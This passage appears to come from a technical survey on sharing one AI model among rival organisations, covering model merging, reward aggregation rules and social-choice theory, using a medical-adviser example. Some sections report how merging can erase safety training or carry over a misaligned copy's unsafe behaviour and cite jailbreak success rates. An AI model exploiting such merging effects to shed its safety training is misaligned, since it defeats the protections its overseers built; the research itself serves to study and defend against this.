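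The most direct test of merging on a real conflict of values comes from Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* They trained versions of Alpaca-7B on different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, merged neighbouring versions, and compared each merge with a model trained directly at the weighting in between. The merges differed from the directly trained models by an average of 1.11 points on the helpfulness score and 1.18 on the harmlessness score. The nearest existing version, used without merging, differed by 1.06 and 2.32. In five of the ten comparisons they detected no difference between merging and direct training, but at the weighting most favourable to helpfulness the merge fell well short of the directly trained model. They used one random seed, and the versions they merged differed by only 0.2 in their weighting, whereas rivals would submit copies from opposite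 ends of the range.

Some researchers bring the copies closer together before merging. *Merge and Guide* (2025) proposes training each copy on a mixture of all the rewards, and *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) proposes training each on a mixture of data weighted towards its own field. To do this, rivals would have to share their rewards or data and train partly for each other's benefit. Rivals willing to do that could probably agree to train jointly.

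### Mild conflicts and disagreeing signs

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, trained four adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, one each for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. A plain average of the four adapters scored 46.4 across five benchmarks, compared with 41.2 for the starting model and 42.3 for ordinary DPO on all the data.

The paper's own merging rule, which resembles TIES but gives extra weight to changes that follow the gradient of the value in question, did much worse at first. The merged model's overall score was 35.7, and its win rate on a chat benchmark was 0.3%, down from the starting model's 29.8%. Further DPO training raised the overall score to 46.4, or to 49.0 when the training also kept the model close to the four specialists. The initial collapse may have happened because the merged changes were too large. When only one of four specialists changes a weight,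 averaging keeps a quarter of the change, while a TIES-like rule keeps all of it. Repairing the damage with further training also means the steward must choose what to train on, which affects everyone.

The four values conflict only mildly. Using the same dataset, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and each of the other three values favoured different answers in 16% to 19% of pairs. For helpfulness and brevity in another dataset, the figure was 77%. Yet when Kim and Lee compared the gradients for the four values, their signs were not all the same on about 71% of the weights examined. For four random gradients, the figure would be 87.5%. The four gradients still pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51. Differences in sign are therefore common even when principals want compatible things, so a steward shouldn't treat them as proof of a dispute.

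### When the larger update takes over

Merging models trained on two safety-related behaviours produced a more worrying result. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale. They trained another to refuse harmful prompts, including disguised ones, and merged the two with equal weights.

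| Model | Correct harm grades | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

Two other merging methods gave similar results. Refusal survived in every merge, while grading accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the updates were not opposed overall. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the weights where the two signs conflicted.

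The refusal specialist had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal set to 9,000, merging by plain averaging or TIES still left grading accuracy at no more than 10.5%. They think the size of the update is the immediate cause, but they haven't isolated it. The smaller dataset also made the refusal specialist worse at refusing, and they did not try merging task vectors of equal length.

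This experiment tested only one pair of behaviours in a very small model, but it resembles a dispute between rivals more than most merging experiments do, because both specialists respond to harmful prompts and one gives a grade where the other declines to answer. If the pattern holds more widely, an insurer with a blunt rule and a large dataset could erase a hospital group's more careful judgements without opposing them directly. Bhandari and colleagues' results suggested that blunt demands have a similar advantage when principals take turns training a model.

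### Predicting a collapse

Evidence from larger models comes mostly from merging different skills, where the principals would not disagree about what a good answer is. Lee and colleagues studied 22 merges of models specialised in subjects such as mathematics, code, medicine and law. Seven were destructive, meaning the merged model performed far worse than the starting model. In one case, averaging a mathematics model with a coding model produced an average score of 49.5 on six tests, compared with 68.0 for the starting model and 61.5 and 64.8 for the specialists.

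Lee and colleagues predict such failures from the variance of the task vectors. For each weight, they compute how widely the specialists' changes spread around their mean. In the three-weight example the variance is 0.09 for the disputed first weight, zero for the second and 0.0025 for the third. They average the variance over many weights to get a number I, and calculate the score

c × √(I/K)

where K is the number of specialists and c is the multiplier applied to the averaged task vector. The score estimates how much random disturbance the merge adds to the starting model, and it takes only minutes to compute.

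Variance above a fixed threshold flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the fifteen harmless ones. Lee and colleagues predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before testing them, and twelve predictions were right. One of the two destructive merges that variance missed combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, which cut the average score from 68.1 to 39.3. Variance probably missed it because it cannot detect a large change that both models share. The overall size of the task vectors distinguished destructive from harmless merges about as well as variance did. Measures of sign conflict were misleading, because they were higher for the harmless merges.

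They also made a merge fail on purpose. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, then continued training both at a higher learning rate. Each copy got better in its own field, but the merged model's average score fell to 35.8, compared with 56.1 for the starting model. So a principal that keeps improving its own copy can make the merged model worse for everybody, and the steward may need to cap the size of updates.

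The repair averages the task vectors first and then shrinks each entry, setting the small ones to zero. On the Japanese and biomedical pair, it brought the score back to 55.9. But in the mathematics and coding merge, the repaired update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average and changed about 0.1% of the weights. Shrinking the whole average to the same length also prevented the collapse. Much of the repair therefore consists of discarding what the specialist models had learned. Some of it survived, since the repaired model scored 65.9 on a coding test, compared with 62.8 for the starting model.

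Other repairs may not transfer between settings. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that infers from the task vectors which inputs each specialist needs to handle, and reports an average improvement of 10.9% over earlier methods that use no data. When Lee and colleagues tried the method on their models, it did not converge in any configuration.

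### Training updates that merge well

The training method affects how well a merge works. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialist versions of Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. They trained one set of specialists with supervised learning on fixed answers and another with reinforcement learning, then merged the specialists in pairs. With the TIES merging method, supervised specialists lost an average of 19% of their performance and reinforcement-learning specialists lost 7.1%. With plain averaging, the gap was smaller, with losses of 22% and 17% respectively.

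Reinforcement learning changed the model much less than supervised training did. In mathematics, the task vector's length was 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 6.50 after supervised training, even though the reinforcement-learning specialist performed better. Ren and colleagues give three reasons why reinforcement-learning specialists merge better. The model learns from answers it was already likely to produce, and the updates shrink as its answers start to earn similar rewards. It learns from its bad answers as well as its good ones, and specialists that learned only from good answers lost more in merging. The combined strength of opposing changes also grew more slowly with reinforcement learning. Size does not fully explain the difference, because random changes as large as those from merging did little harm to either kind of specialist.

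The same advantage appeared in models with 3 billion and 24 billion weights. But a program can check the answers to all five tasks, so the specialists were never trained with conflicting standards for what deserved a reward. An insurer might also need a large update, whichever method it used, to make the adviser do something it now rarely does.

Another approach prevents clashes by deciding in advance which parts of the model each party may change. In *CAMFT*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measure the gradients for every task on 500 examples each. They look for directions in the weights that several tasks rely on but would change in different ways, and reserve each of those with the most conflict for the task that depends on it most. Each task then trains about 10% of the available directions. When they merged seven tasks in Llama-3.2-1B with TIES, CAMFT's average score was 0.464,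 compared with 0.418 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.329 for LoRA. Without the conflict estimates, CAMFT scored 0.395.

The tasks ranged from judging the stance of a text to summarising meetings, so this is also evidence about skills. The method needs examples of every task before anyone starts training, so it is awkward for principals who join later or keep their data secret. Separate directions also cannot settle the dispute over the patient's question, because both principals' changes affect the same reply.

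### One unsafe copy

A merge can also pass a principal's bad behaviour on to the merged model. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. A steward could use an average that gives outliers less weight, but this may also discount updates from an honest principal with unusual goals.

Merging can weaken safety training even when no copy is malicious. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models, which lacked that training. Scores on a test of toxic text worsened towards those of the base models, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. If only one of three principals added safety training to a shared model, plain averaging of the three copies would keep a third of the change that training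 made to the weights. It would be better to complete the safety training before the principals take their copies.

Later methods try to protect safety during the merge. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined a safety-trained Llama-3-8B chat model with a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist. Harmful requests from a standard test succeeded 21.5% of the time against the chat model, 61.25% against the coding specialist and 41.25% against a TIES merge of all three. Merging them with LED-Merging instead lowered the rate to 20.75%. The resulting model solved 52.4% of school mathematics problems, about the same as the TIES merge but far below the mathematics specialist's 79.0%.

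One method uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for each task, and leaves any that matter for more than one task at their starting values. This protects safety when the starting weights are harmless. If principals disagreed about the model's values, the method would favour whichever principal was happiest with the starting model, because the contested weights would not change.

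## How should conflicting rewards be combined?

When models are merged, a principal's influence depends partly on how far its training happened to move the weights. A steward who collects reward models can set that influence openly by choosing an aggregation rule. But reasonable rules differ on what the adviser should tell the patient, and some give a different result when a principal changes only the units of its scores.

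### Average, minimum and product

Write V₁, …, V_M for M principals' valuations of a model, meaning their average rewards over its answers. The simplest rule is the weighted sum

w₁V₁ + … + w_M V_M

where the steward chooses the weights w₁, …, w_M, which add up to 1. With equal weights this is the average, and a gain of 0.1 counts the same whoever receives it. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, compare the average with two rules that favour principals who would otherwise do badly. The minimum, min(V₁, …, V_M), judges a model only by its value to the worst-off principal. The Nash product, (V₁ × … × V_M)^(1/M), responds to proportional changes, so doubling one principal's valuation makes up for halving another's.

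Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. If r₁, …, r_M are the principals' rewards for an answer, its combined reward is

(1/α) log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_M))/M]

As α approaches zero, this family approaches the average. Large negative values bring it close to the minimum, and large positive values bring it close to the maximum, which depends only on the principal with the highest valuation. Zhong and colleagues use a different family, which raises each valuation to the power α before averaging. It gives the average at α = 1 and the Nash product at α = 0, and it approaches the minimum as α falls.

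The table applies these rules to the scores for recommending the costly treatment (T), recommending the cheaper one (C) and setting out both (B).

| Rule | T | C | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.500 | T |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.500 | T |
| Park and colleagues' rule, α = −1 | 0.448 | 0.334 | 0.500 | B |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | B |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | B |

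In Park and colleagues' family of aggregation rules, the choice switches from T to B at an α of about −0.4, so even mild concern for the insurer, which scores T at 0, changes the advice.

Park and colleagues defend their family with six axioms. For example, the principals' names should not matter, and a principal that is indifferent between two answers should not affect the choice between them. Another axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours shifting reward from a better-off principal to a worse-off one. Rules with positive α violate this principle as economists usually state it, which is a good reason for a steward to avoid the maximum and rules close to it.

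The table assumes that the adviser must give every patient the same answer. If it can vary its answer, the average is still highest when every patient gets T, and the minimum is still highest when every patient gets B, but the Nash product is highest when about 90% of patients get B and 10% get T.

The result also depends on whether the steward applies the rule to each answer, as Park and colleagues do, or to the principals' valuations over all prompts, as Zhong and colleagues do. Suppose the hospital group cares most about cancer questions and the insurer cares most about painkillers. On each topic, the answer favoured by the principal that cares more is worth 1 to that principal and 0.3 to the other, while a compromise is worth 0.5 to each. If the steward maximises the lower of the two valuations for each answer, it picks the compromise on both topics, and each principal averages 0.5. If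 it maximises the lower of the two overall valuations, each principal gets its favoured answer on the topic it cares about most and averages 0.65. Rivals with different priorities should prefer the second method, although the first is easier to train on because it yields an ordinary reward for every answer.

As with training for a single principal, the penalty for drifting from the starting model usually keeps the trained model from always giving the top-scoring answer. At the optimum, an answer's probability is again proportional to p₀ × e^(r/λ), where p₀ is its starting probability, r the combined reward and λ the penalty strength. With λ = 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, a model trained on the average reward gives T 51% of the time, B 36% and C 13%. A model trained on the minimum reward gives B 99% of the time. If the starting model already gave B 60%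 of the time and the others 20% each, training on the average would produce a model that gives B 63% of the time and T 29%. Whoever supplies the starting model therefore influences the outcome, even though they don't appear in the formula that combines the rewards.

### The argument for adding rewards up

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for sums in 1955. Suppose every principal judges a random mixture of answers by its expected utility (here, its average reward), and the steward's objective works the same way. Suppose also that the steward is indifferent between two mixtures whenever all the principals are. Then the steward's objective must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, plus a constant. This is because the steward's valuation can depend only on the principals' valuations, and everyone, including the steward, values a half-and-half combination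 of two mixtures exactly midway between the two. Only a linear formula always preserves midpoints. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors have proved the theorem in several ways. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which is critical of preference aggregation, AI alignment researchers usually appeal to this theorem when they argue for aggregation.

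The theorem assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. But the hospital group and the insurer may disagree about how many relapses the costly treatment prevents. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that when principals disagree in this way, a fixed weighted sum can be worse for them than weights that shift as evidence comes in.

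*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces two long-running disputes about Harsanyi's theorem, one over its ethical meaning and one over fairness. Amartya Sen and John Weymark are among those who questioned its ethical meaning. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that reproduce a person's choices between gambles. They need not measure how well off the person is, so their sum across people need not measure total welfare.

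Peter Diamond raised the fairness objection in 1967. Suppose the hospital group scores T at 1 and C at 0, and the insurer does the reverse. The scores sum to 1 whether the model always recommends T, always recommends C or tosses a coin for each patient, so a steward who maximises the sum has no reason to prefer the coin. Most people would say the coin is fairer. The Nash product also ranks it highest, at 0.5 compared with 0 for the other two policies. Preferring the coin violates Harsanyi's assumption that the steward judges mixtures by expected utility, so someone who finds the coin fairer has a reason to reject that assumption.

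If the insurer cares about fair treatment, including that in its reward, as a defender of sums might propose, seems unlikely to work for a shared model, because each principal's reward model scores one answer at a time and can't account for how often that principal has lost. Harsanyi's argument also doesn't specify the weights, which rivals are likely to fight over.

### Scales and weights

Multiplying all of a principal's scores by two does not change which answers or mixtures it prefers. Nor does adding one to all of them. Yet both changes can alter what the steward chooses:

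| Insurer's scores for T, C and B | Average | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.9, 0.5 (original) | T | B | B |
| 0, 1.8, 1.0 (doubled) | C | B | B |
| 1, 1.9, 1.5 (raised by one) | T | T | T |

Doubling the insurer's scores gives C a total of 2.1, against 2.0 for B and 1.6 for T. The average therefore depends on the size of each principal's units, but not on where each principal puts zero. The reverse is true of the Nash product. Raising the insurer's scores by one makes it look well off whatever happens, so neither the product nor the minimum protects it any longer. The minimum can also depend on units, although doubling the insurer's scores makes no difference to it here.

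A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, because comparisons only determine the differences between rewards. Zhong and colleagues set the zero by adding a constant to every reward, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. For rival organisations, that could be the value each would get from training a separate model. Measuring rewards from that value before multiplying the rewards together would be easier to defend than adding an arbitrary constant.

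Mismatched reward scales cause problems in ordinary training too. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. In one example with three rewards, *CorrGRPO* (2026) calculates that the reward with the largest scale accounted for 91.1% of the variance that determines this spread. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward before combining them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes the training of a medical model, calls mismatched scales the primary obstacle to optimising several rewards together. Its developers measured each reward on a large sample of the starting model's answers and used those measurements to set a fixed conversion to a common scale, because training became unstable when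 the statistics kept changing.

Normalisation makes scores comparable only by assuming that the stakes are equal. If the steward stretches every principal's scores for the patient's question to run from 0 to 1, the average for T rises to 0.667 and the average for B to 0.574. T's lead nearly triples, mainly because the patients' association's scores ranged only from 0.3 to 0.6, so stretching them exaggerates a mild preference. It would be better to set one scale per principal over a large set of prompts that all the principals agreed on. A principal's scores could then still reflect that it cares more about some questions than others, but the choice of prompts would affect its influence.

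Even with agreed scales, small changes in weight can decide the outcome. T wins if all three organisations have equal weight. If the insurer has 40% and the other two split the rest, B wins, and if it has 50%, C wins. An insurer with half the weight has the same influence as one that doubled its scores under equal weights. Zhong and colleagues call equal weighting a normative choice and leave that choice to someone outside their method. Weighting by number of members, which Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning service allows, is no more neutral, because an insurer with millions of customers would outweigh a hospital group that may have a few thousand staff who know far more about the treatment.

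### Pooled comparisons are votes

In most preference training, developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model instead of combining separate ones. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

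Suppose the three principals contribute equal numbers of comparisons and always choose the answer they score higher. The hospital group and the patients' association both rank T above B and B above C, while the insurer ranks them in reverse. T wins two-thirds of its comparisons, B half and C a third, so T ranks first when the comparisons are pooled. Doubling the insurer's scores wouldn't change this result, because its comparisons depend only on the order of its scores.

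Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three labellers rank the answers T, B, C and two others rank them B, C, T. T beats B by three votes to two, but Borda count picks B because B wins 70% of its comparisons and T wins only 60%. B scores higher because everybody prefers it to C. If nobody had compared T or B with C, T would have won. A steward who pools comparisons can therefore change the result by choosing which answers people see.

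No rule based only on rankings avoids every problem of this kind. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains, Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two answers without regard to how people rank other answers. He proved that, with three or more answers, only a dictatorship meets these conditions. Reward scores avoid the theorem because they show how strong preferences are, but the principals' scores must then be on comparable scales.

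A steward can also choose other voting rules. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training losses that correspond to different classical voting rules, so choosing a loss is an explicit choice of how to aggregate.

Pooling comparisons can also hide a compromise. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half the population scores three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the two halves choose with equal consistency, every answer wins half its pooled comparisons, so the data don't distinguish the middle answer from the other two. If the steward records who made each comparison, it can fit a reward model for each half and combine them using the minimum or the Nash product, both of which favour the middle answer. A steward can identify the organisations sharing its model, so it has little reason to discard this information.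 The problem remains within any organisation that builds its own reward model by pooling comparisons from staff who disagree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on language models by pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (one written to get round safety training) above a safe one. The rate was 3.7% when the reward model was trained only on harmlessness comparisons, 52.4% when trained only on helpfulness, and 25.1% when trained on both. They then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for ordinary pooling. The method works rather like the minimum rule, but doesn't require a record of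 who labelled what.

Sometimes no single reward can fit the pooled comparisons. If one principal ranks three answers T, B, C, another B, C, T and the third C, T, B, then two-thirds prefer T to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to T. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a reward model with a more detailed internal representation can expose more of these cycles, because it distinguishes more answers. A cruder model treats similar answers as identical and so misses real preferences. In their experiments on three real preference datasets, the best fit often came at an intermediate level of detail. This suggests that a larger reward model will not by itself resolve disagreements between principals.

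### When everybody's preference loses

If every principal prefers one answer to another, the combined reward should presumably score that answer higher. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that standard reward training can violate it. In their model, linear social choice, a list of numbers describes each answer's features, and every principal's reward is a weighted sum of those features. The fitted reward must have the same form, so changing its score for one answer also changes its scores for others.

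Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs only one principal. In this numerical version of their case, an answer has two features, practical detail and honesty about risk, which the principal weights at 0.5 and 1.

| Answer | Detail | Honesty | Principal's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
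| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The principal prefers Z to Y. Suppose the fitted weight vector can have a length of at most 1. The comparisons of X with Y and Z involve large differences in detail, so ranking those pairs correctly reduces the loss far more than ranking Z and Y correctly. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on detail, and the fitted reward ranks Y above Z.

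With several principals, disagreement limits the weights in a similar way, because large weights produce a large loss on any comparison where the principals choose opposite answers. The strongest disagreements can then leave the reward model too little capacity to learn a small point of agreement. For the shared adviser, disagreement over treatments could keep the reward model from learning a preference for honesty that all three organisations share.

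The problem can also occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They also prove that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared options are equal in length and spread evenly across all directions, a condition no real dataset meets exactly. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that guarantees Pareto optimality and reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a consistent and achievable one exists. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a later algorithm that is practical to run and violates both requirements less often than the standard linear method. These results do not show how often the problem occurs in large reward models that learn their own features. A steward can easily check for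 it in their own model by collecting pairs on which all the principals agree and testing whether the combined reward ranks them the same way.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose because it uses comparisons instead of utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model it produces. A distortion of 2 means users could get half the average utility that was achievable.

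The analysis assumes that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and compares answers with some randomness, controlled by a number β. At β = 5, a user who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while a user who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so only 62% of the time. Stronger preferences therefore produce more consistent choices, but this effect levels off as the rate approaches 100%.

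The following numbers illustrate their main construction. One user in five values answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value A at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the pooled data give no hint that A is special. Yet A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

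(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, achieves this limit. Ordinary RLHF and DPO do worse. At β = 5, their worst-case distortion is somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4 when the model can move freely. With a cap on drift from the starting model, their distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when labellers mostly compare answers with one popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted reward is then accurate for that answer but inaccurate for the others, and the cap forces training to choose among the others.

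A steward who knows which principal made each comparison can do better, because a principal's repeated choices show how strong its preferences are. But this works only if principals with equally strong preferences are equally consistent. An insurer whose labellers follow a strict written rule will hardly ever contradict itself, so its preferences will look much stronger than those of a hospital group whose doctors use their own judgement.

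### A small principal with an intense objection

Suppose a small kidney charity joins the other three principals. It wants the adviser to include a warning that could save the lives of patients with a rare condition, so it scores answers 1 with the warning and 0 without it. The other three find the warning a slight nuisance and score answers 0.5 with it and 0.6 without it.

| Rule | Without warning | With warning | Choice |
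|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.450 | 0.625 | With |
| Average, charity has 5% of the weight | 0.570 | 0.525 | Without |
| Pooled comparisons, equal numbers from each | 75% | 25% | Without |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.595 | With |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.500 | With |

The weighted average includes the warning only if the charity has at least an eleventh of the weight. Pooling the comparisons leaves it out even when the charity supplies a quarter of them, because a comparison records a slight nuisance and a threat to life the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of its users are well off. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this failure minority erasure.

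Maximising the minimum score protects the charity too much. Suppose the charity also wants every answer to begin with a page about kidney disease. It scores answers 0.1 without the page and 0.2 with it, while the other three principals score them 0.6 without the page and 0.2 with it. Maximising the minimum would add the page, but maximising the average or the Nash product would leave it out. Using the minimum gives great power to a principal that is hard to please, whether or not its displeasure is justified. The Nash product gives the sensible result in both cases, provided that the principals can agree on what a score of zero means.

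A weighted average can achieve something similar with a floor, a level below which no principal's valuation may fall. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a floor works by adding weight to any principal that would otherwise fall below it. In the first kidney example, a floor of 0.5 for the charity makes the adviser include the warning half the time. The charity's effective weight rises from 5% to about 9.1%, the point at which including the warning and leaving it out score equally on the steward's objective.

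The same paper describes what pooled training does without a floor. If the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect on people's welfare is the same as if it answered each question by copying a randomly chosen labeller. In the medical example, giving the favourite answer of one of the three principals, chosen at random, would yield T two-thirds of the time and C one-third. The average valuation would be 0.489, lower than the 0.5 from always giving B, which is nobody's favourite. Copying a random labeller gives labellers little reason to misreport their preferences, but it can miss compromises like B.

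Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. The average, pooled training and the random-labeller rule each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making others worse off. The test used individual annotators and a simplified linear model of their preferences. Rival organisations could be harder to protect, because if a few of them have large, opposed interests, there may be no policy that satisfies every floor.

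A floor also depends on the principal's own account of how badly it would suffer, which it could exaggerate. The steward should therefore ask for evidence of the harm as well as a low score.

### Goals that harm outsiders

Suppose a medicine is scarce, and the adviser could tell the principals' patients to stock up on it (D). The hospital group, the insurer and the patients' association all score D at 0.8, but D leaves patients elsewhere without the medicine. D now wins under the average, the Nash product and the minimum. Pareto optimality also requires the steward to rank D above B, since all three principals prefer D. With the same training settings as before, a model trained on the average would give D about 88% of the time.

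The outsiders could have a principal of their own. If it scored D at 0 and everything else at 0.5, the average would still favour D (0.6, against 0.525 for T), while the minimum and the Nash product would switch to B. But rules that protect the worst-off protect bad goals as well as good ones. If the insurer wanted the adviser to mislead other companies' customers, the minimum would protect that wish as firmly as it protects the charity's warning.

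The steward therefore has to decide which goals may count before combining any rewards. Zhong and colleagues take as given who the parties are and whether their preferences are admissible, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave it to governance to decide who should set the weights and floors. LaCroix distinguishes the companies and developers behind a system from the people it affects, and argues that those most affected often have the least power to correct it. Principals who pay for the training have an interest in limiting how many parties are counted.

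Subtracting a penalty for harm to outsiders is a weaker safeguard than a prohibition. A large enough gain for the principals outweighs any fixed penalty. With λ = 0.1, a penalty of 1 on the combined reward divides the odds of a harmful answer by about 22,000, so a shared model with millions of users would still give that answer sometimes. A prohibition is safer for severe harms, though it too needs enforcement outside the reward, such as blocking the answer before the user sees it. For lesser harms, a floor for outsiders is more practical, because nearly every answer that helps one group leaves another at least slightly worse off.

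## How should influence be shared as updates keep arriving?

A steward can treat every update fairly and still treat a principal unfairly over a year of updates. Suppose the three organisations vote on each proposed update to the medical adviser, and the hospital group and the patients' association always vote together against the insurer. The insurer loses every vote by two to one. No single result looks wrong, but the insurer has no influence. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a fixed 51% of voters can decide 100% of the rounds. The winning group needn't even be a majority. In an example from *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026), a third of a group of friends always vote for the same pizza restaurant and win every week, because the others, who all hate pizza, can't agree on an alternative.

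Shutting out a minority can also reduce the total value a group gets from its decisions. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) describes a majority of 55 people and a minority of 45 who disagree on three issues. Winning the first, second and third issues is worth 3, 2 and 1 to each member of the majority, and 1, 2 and 3 to each member of the minority. Under majority voting, the majority wins all three, for a total value of 330. Giving the third issue to the minority would raise the total to 410.

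A steward who adds up rewards would get that case right, but could also leave a principal on the losing side of every dispute. If the hospital group gains 1 from each disputed update and the insurer gains 0.9 from blocking it, the steward always sides with the hospital group.

### Weights that follow forecasts

When principals disagree about facts, they may all want the weights to change over time. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell prove in *Servant of Many Masters* how the weights must move if the model's policy is to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. With two principals, the model must choose at each step the action that maximises

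w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ is the first principal's starting weight, and P₁(o) is the probability that its beliefs assigned to everything the model has observed, given the model's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first principal expects from the action. The other three terms are the same quantities for the second principal.

Suppose the hospital group and the insurer start with weights of 0.5 each. The hospital group puts the probability that relapses will fall next year at 0.9, and the insurer puts it at 0.1. If relapses fall, multiplying each organisation's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome gives 0.45 and 0.05. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the hospital group a new weight of 0.9 and the insurer 0.1. If relapses don't fall, the insurer gets 0.9 and the hospital group 0.1.

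Critch and Russell use the example of a cake to explain why both sides would agree to this. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. No fixed weights can produce it.

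But the extra value exists only in their expectations. Whatever the colour, the robot delivers a total of 30 instead of 40. A steward who thinks both parties are overconfident has a good reason to refuse such a bet on their behalf. The rule also gives more weight to the better forecaster's values, even though accurate forecasts are not evidence of better values.

Small differences in forecasting skill add up. Suppose a type of event happens 60% of the time, and the hospital group always gives it a probability of 0.6 while the insurer always gives it 0.5. The hospital group's weight rises from 50% to 60% after 20 typical events, and to 98% after 200.

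### Would the loser keep to the bargain?

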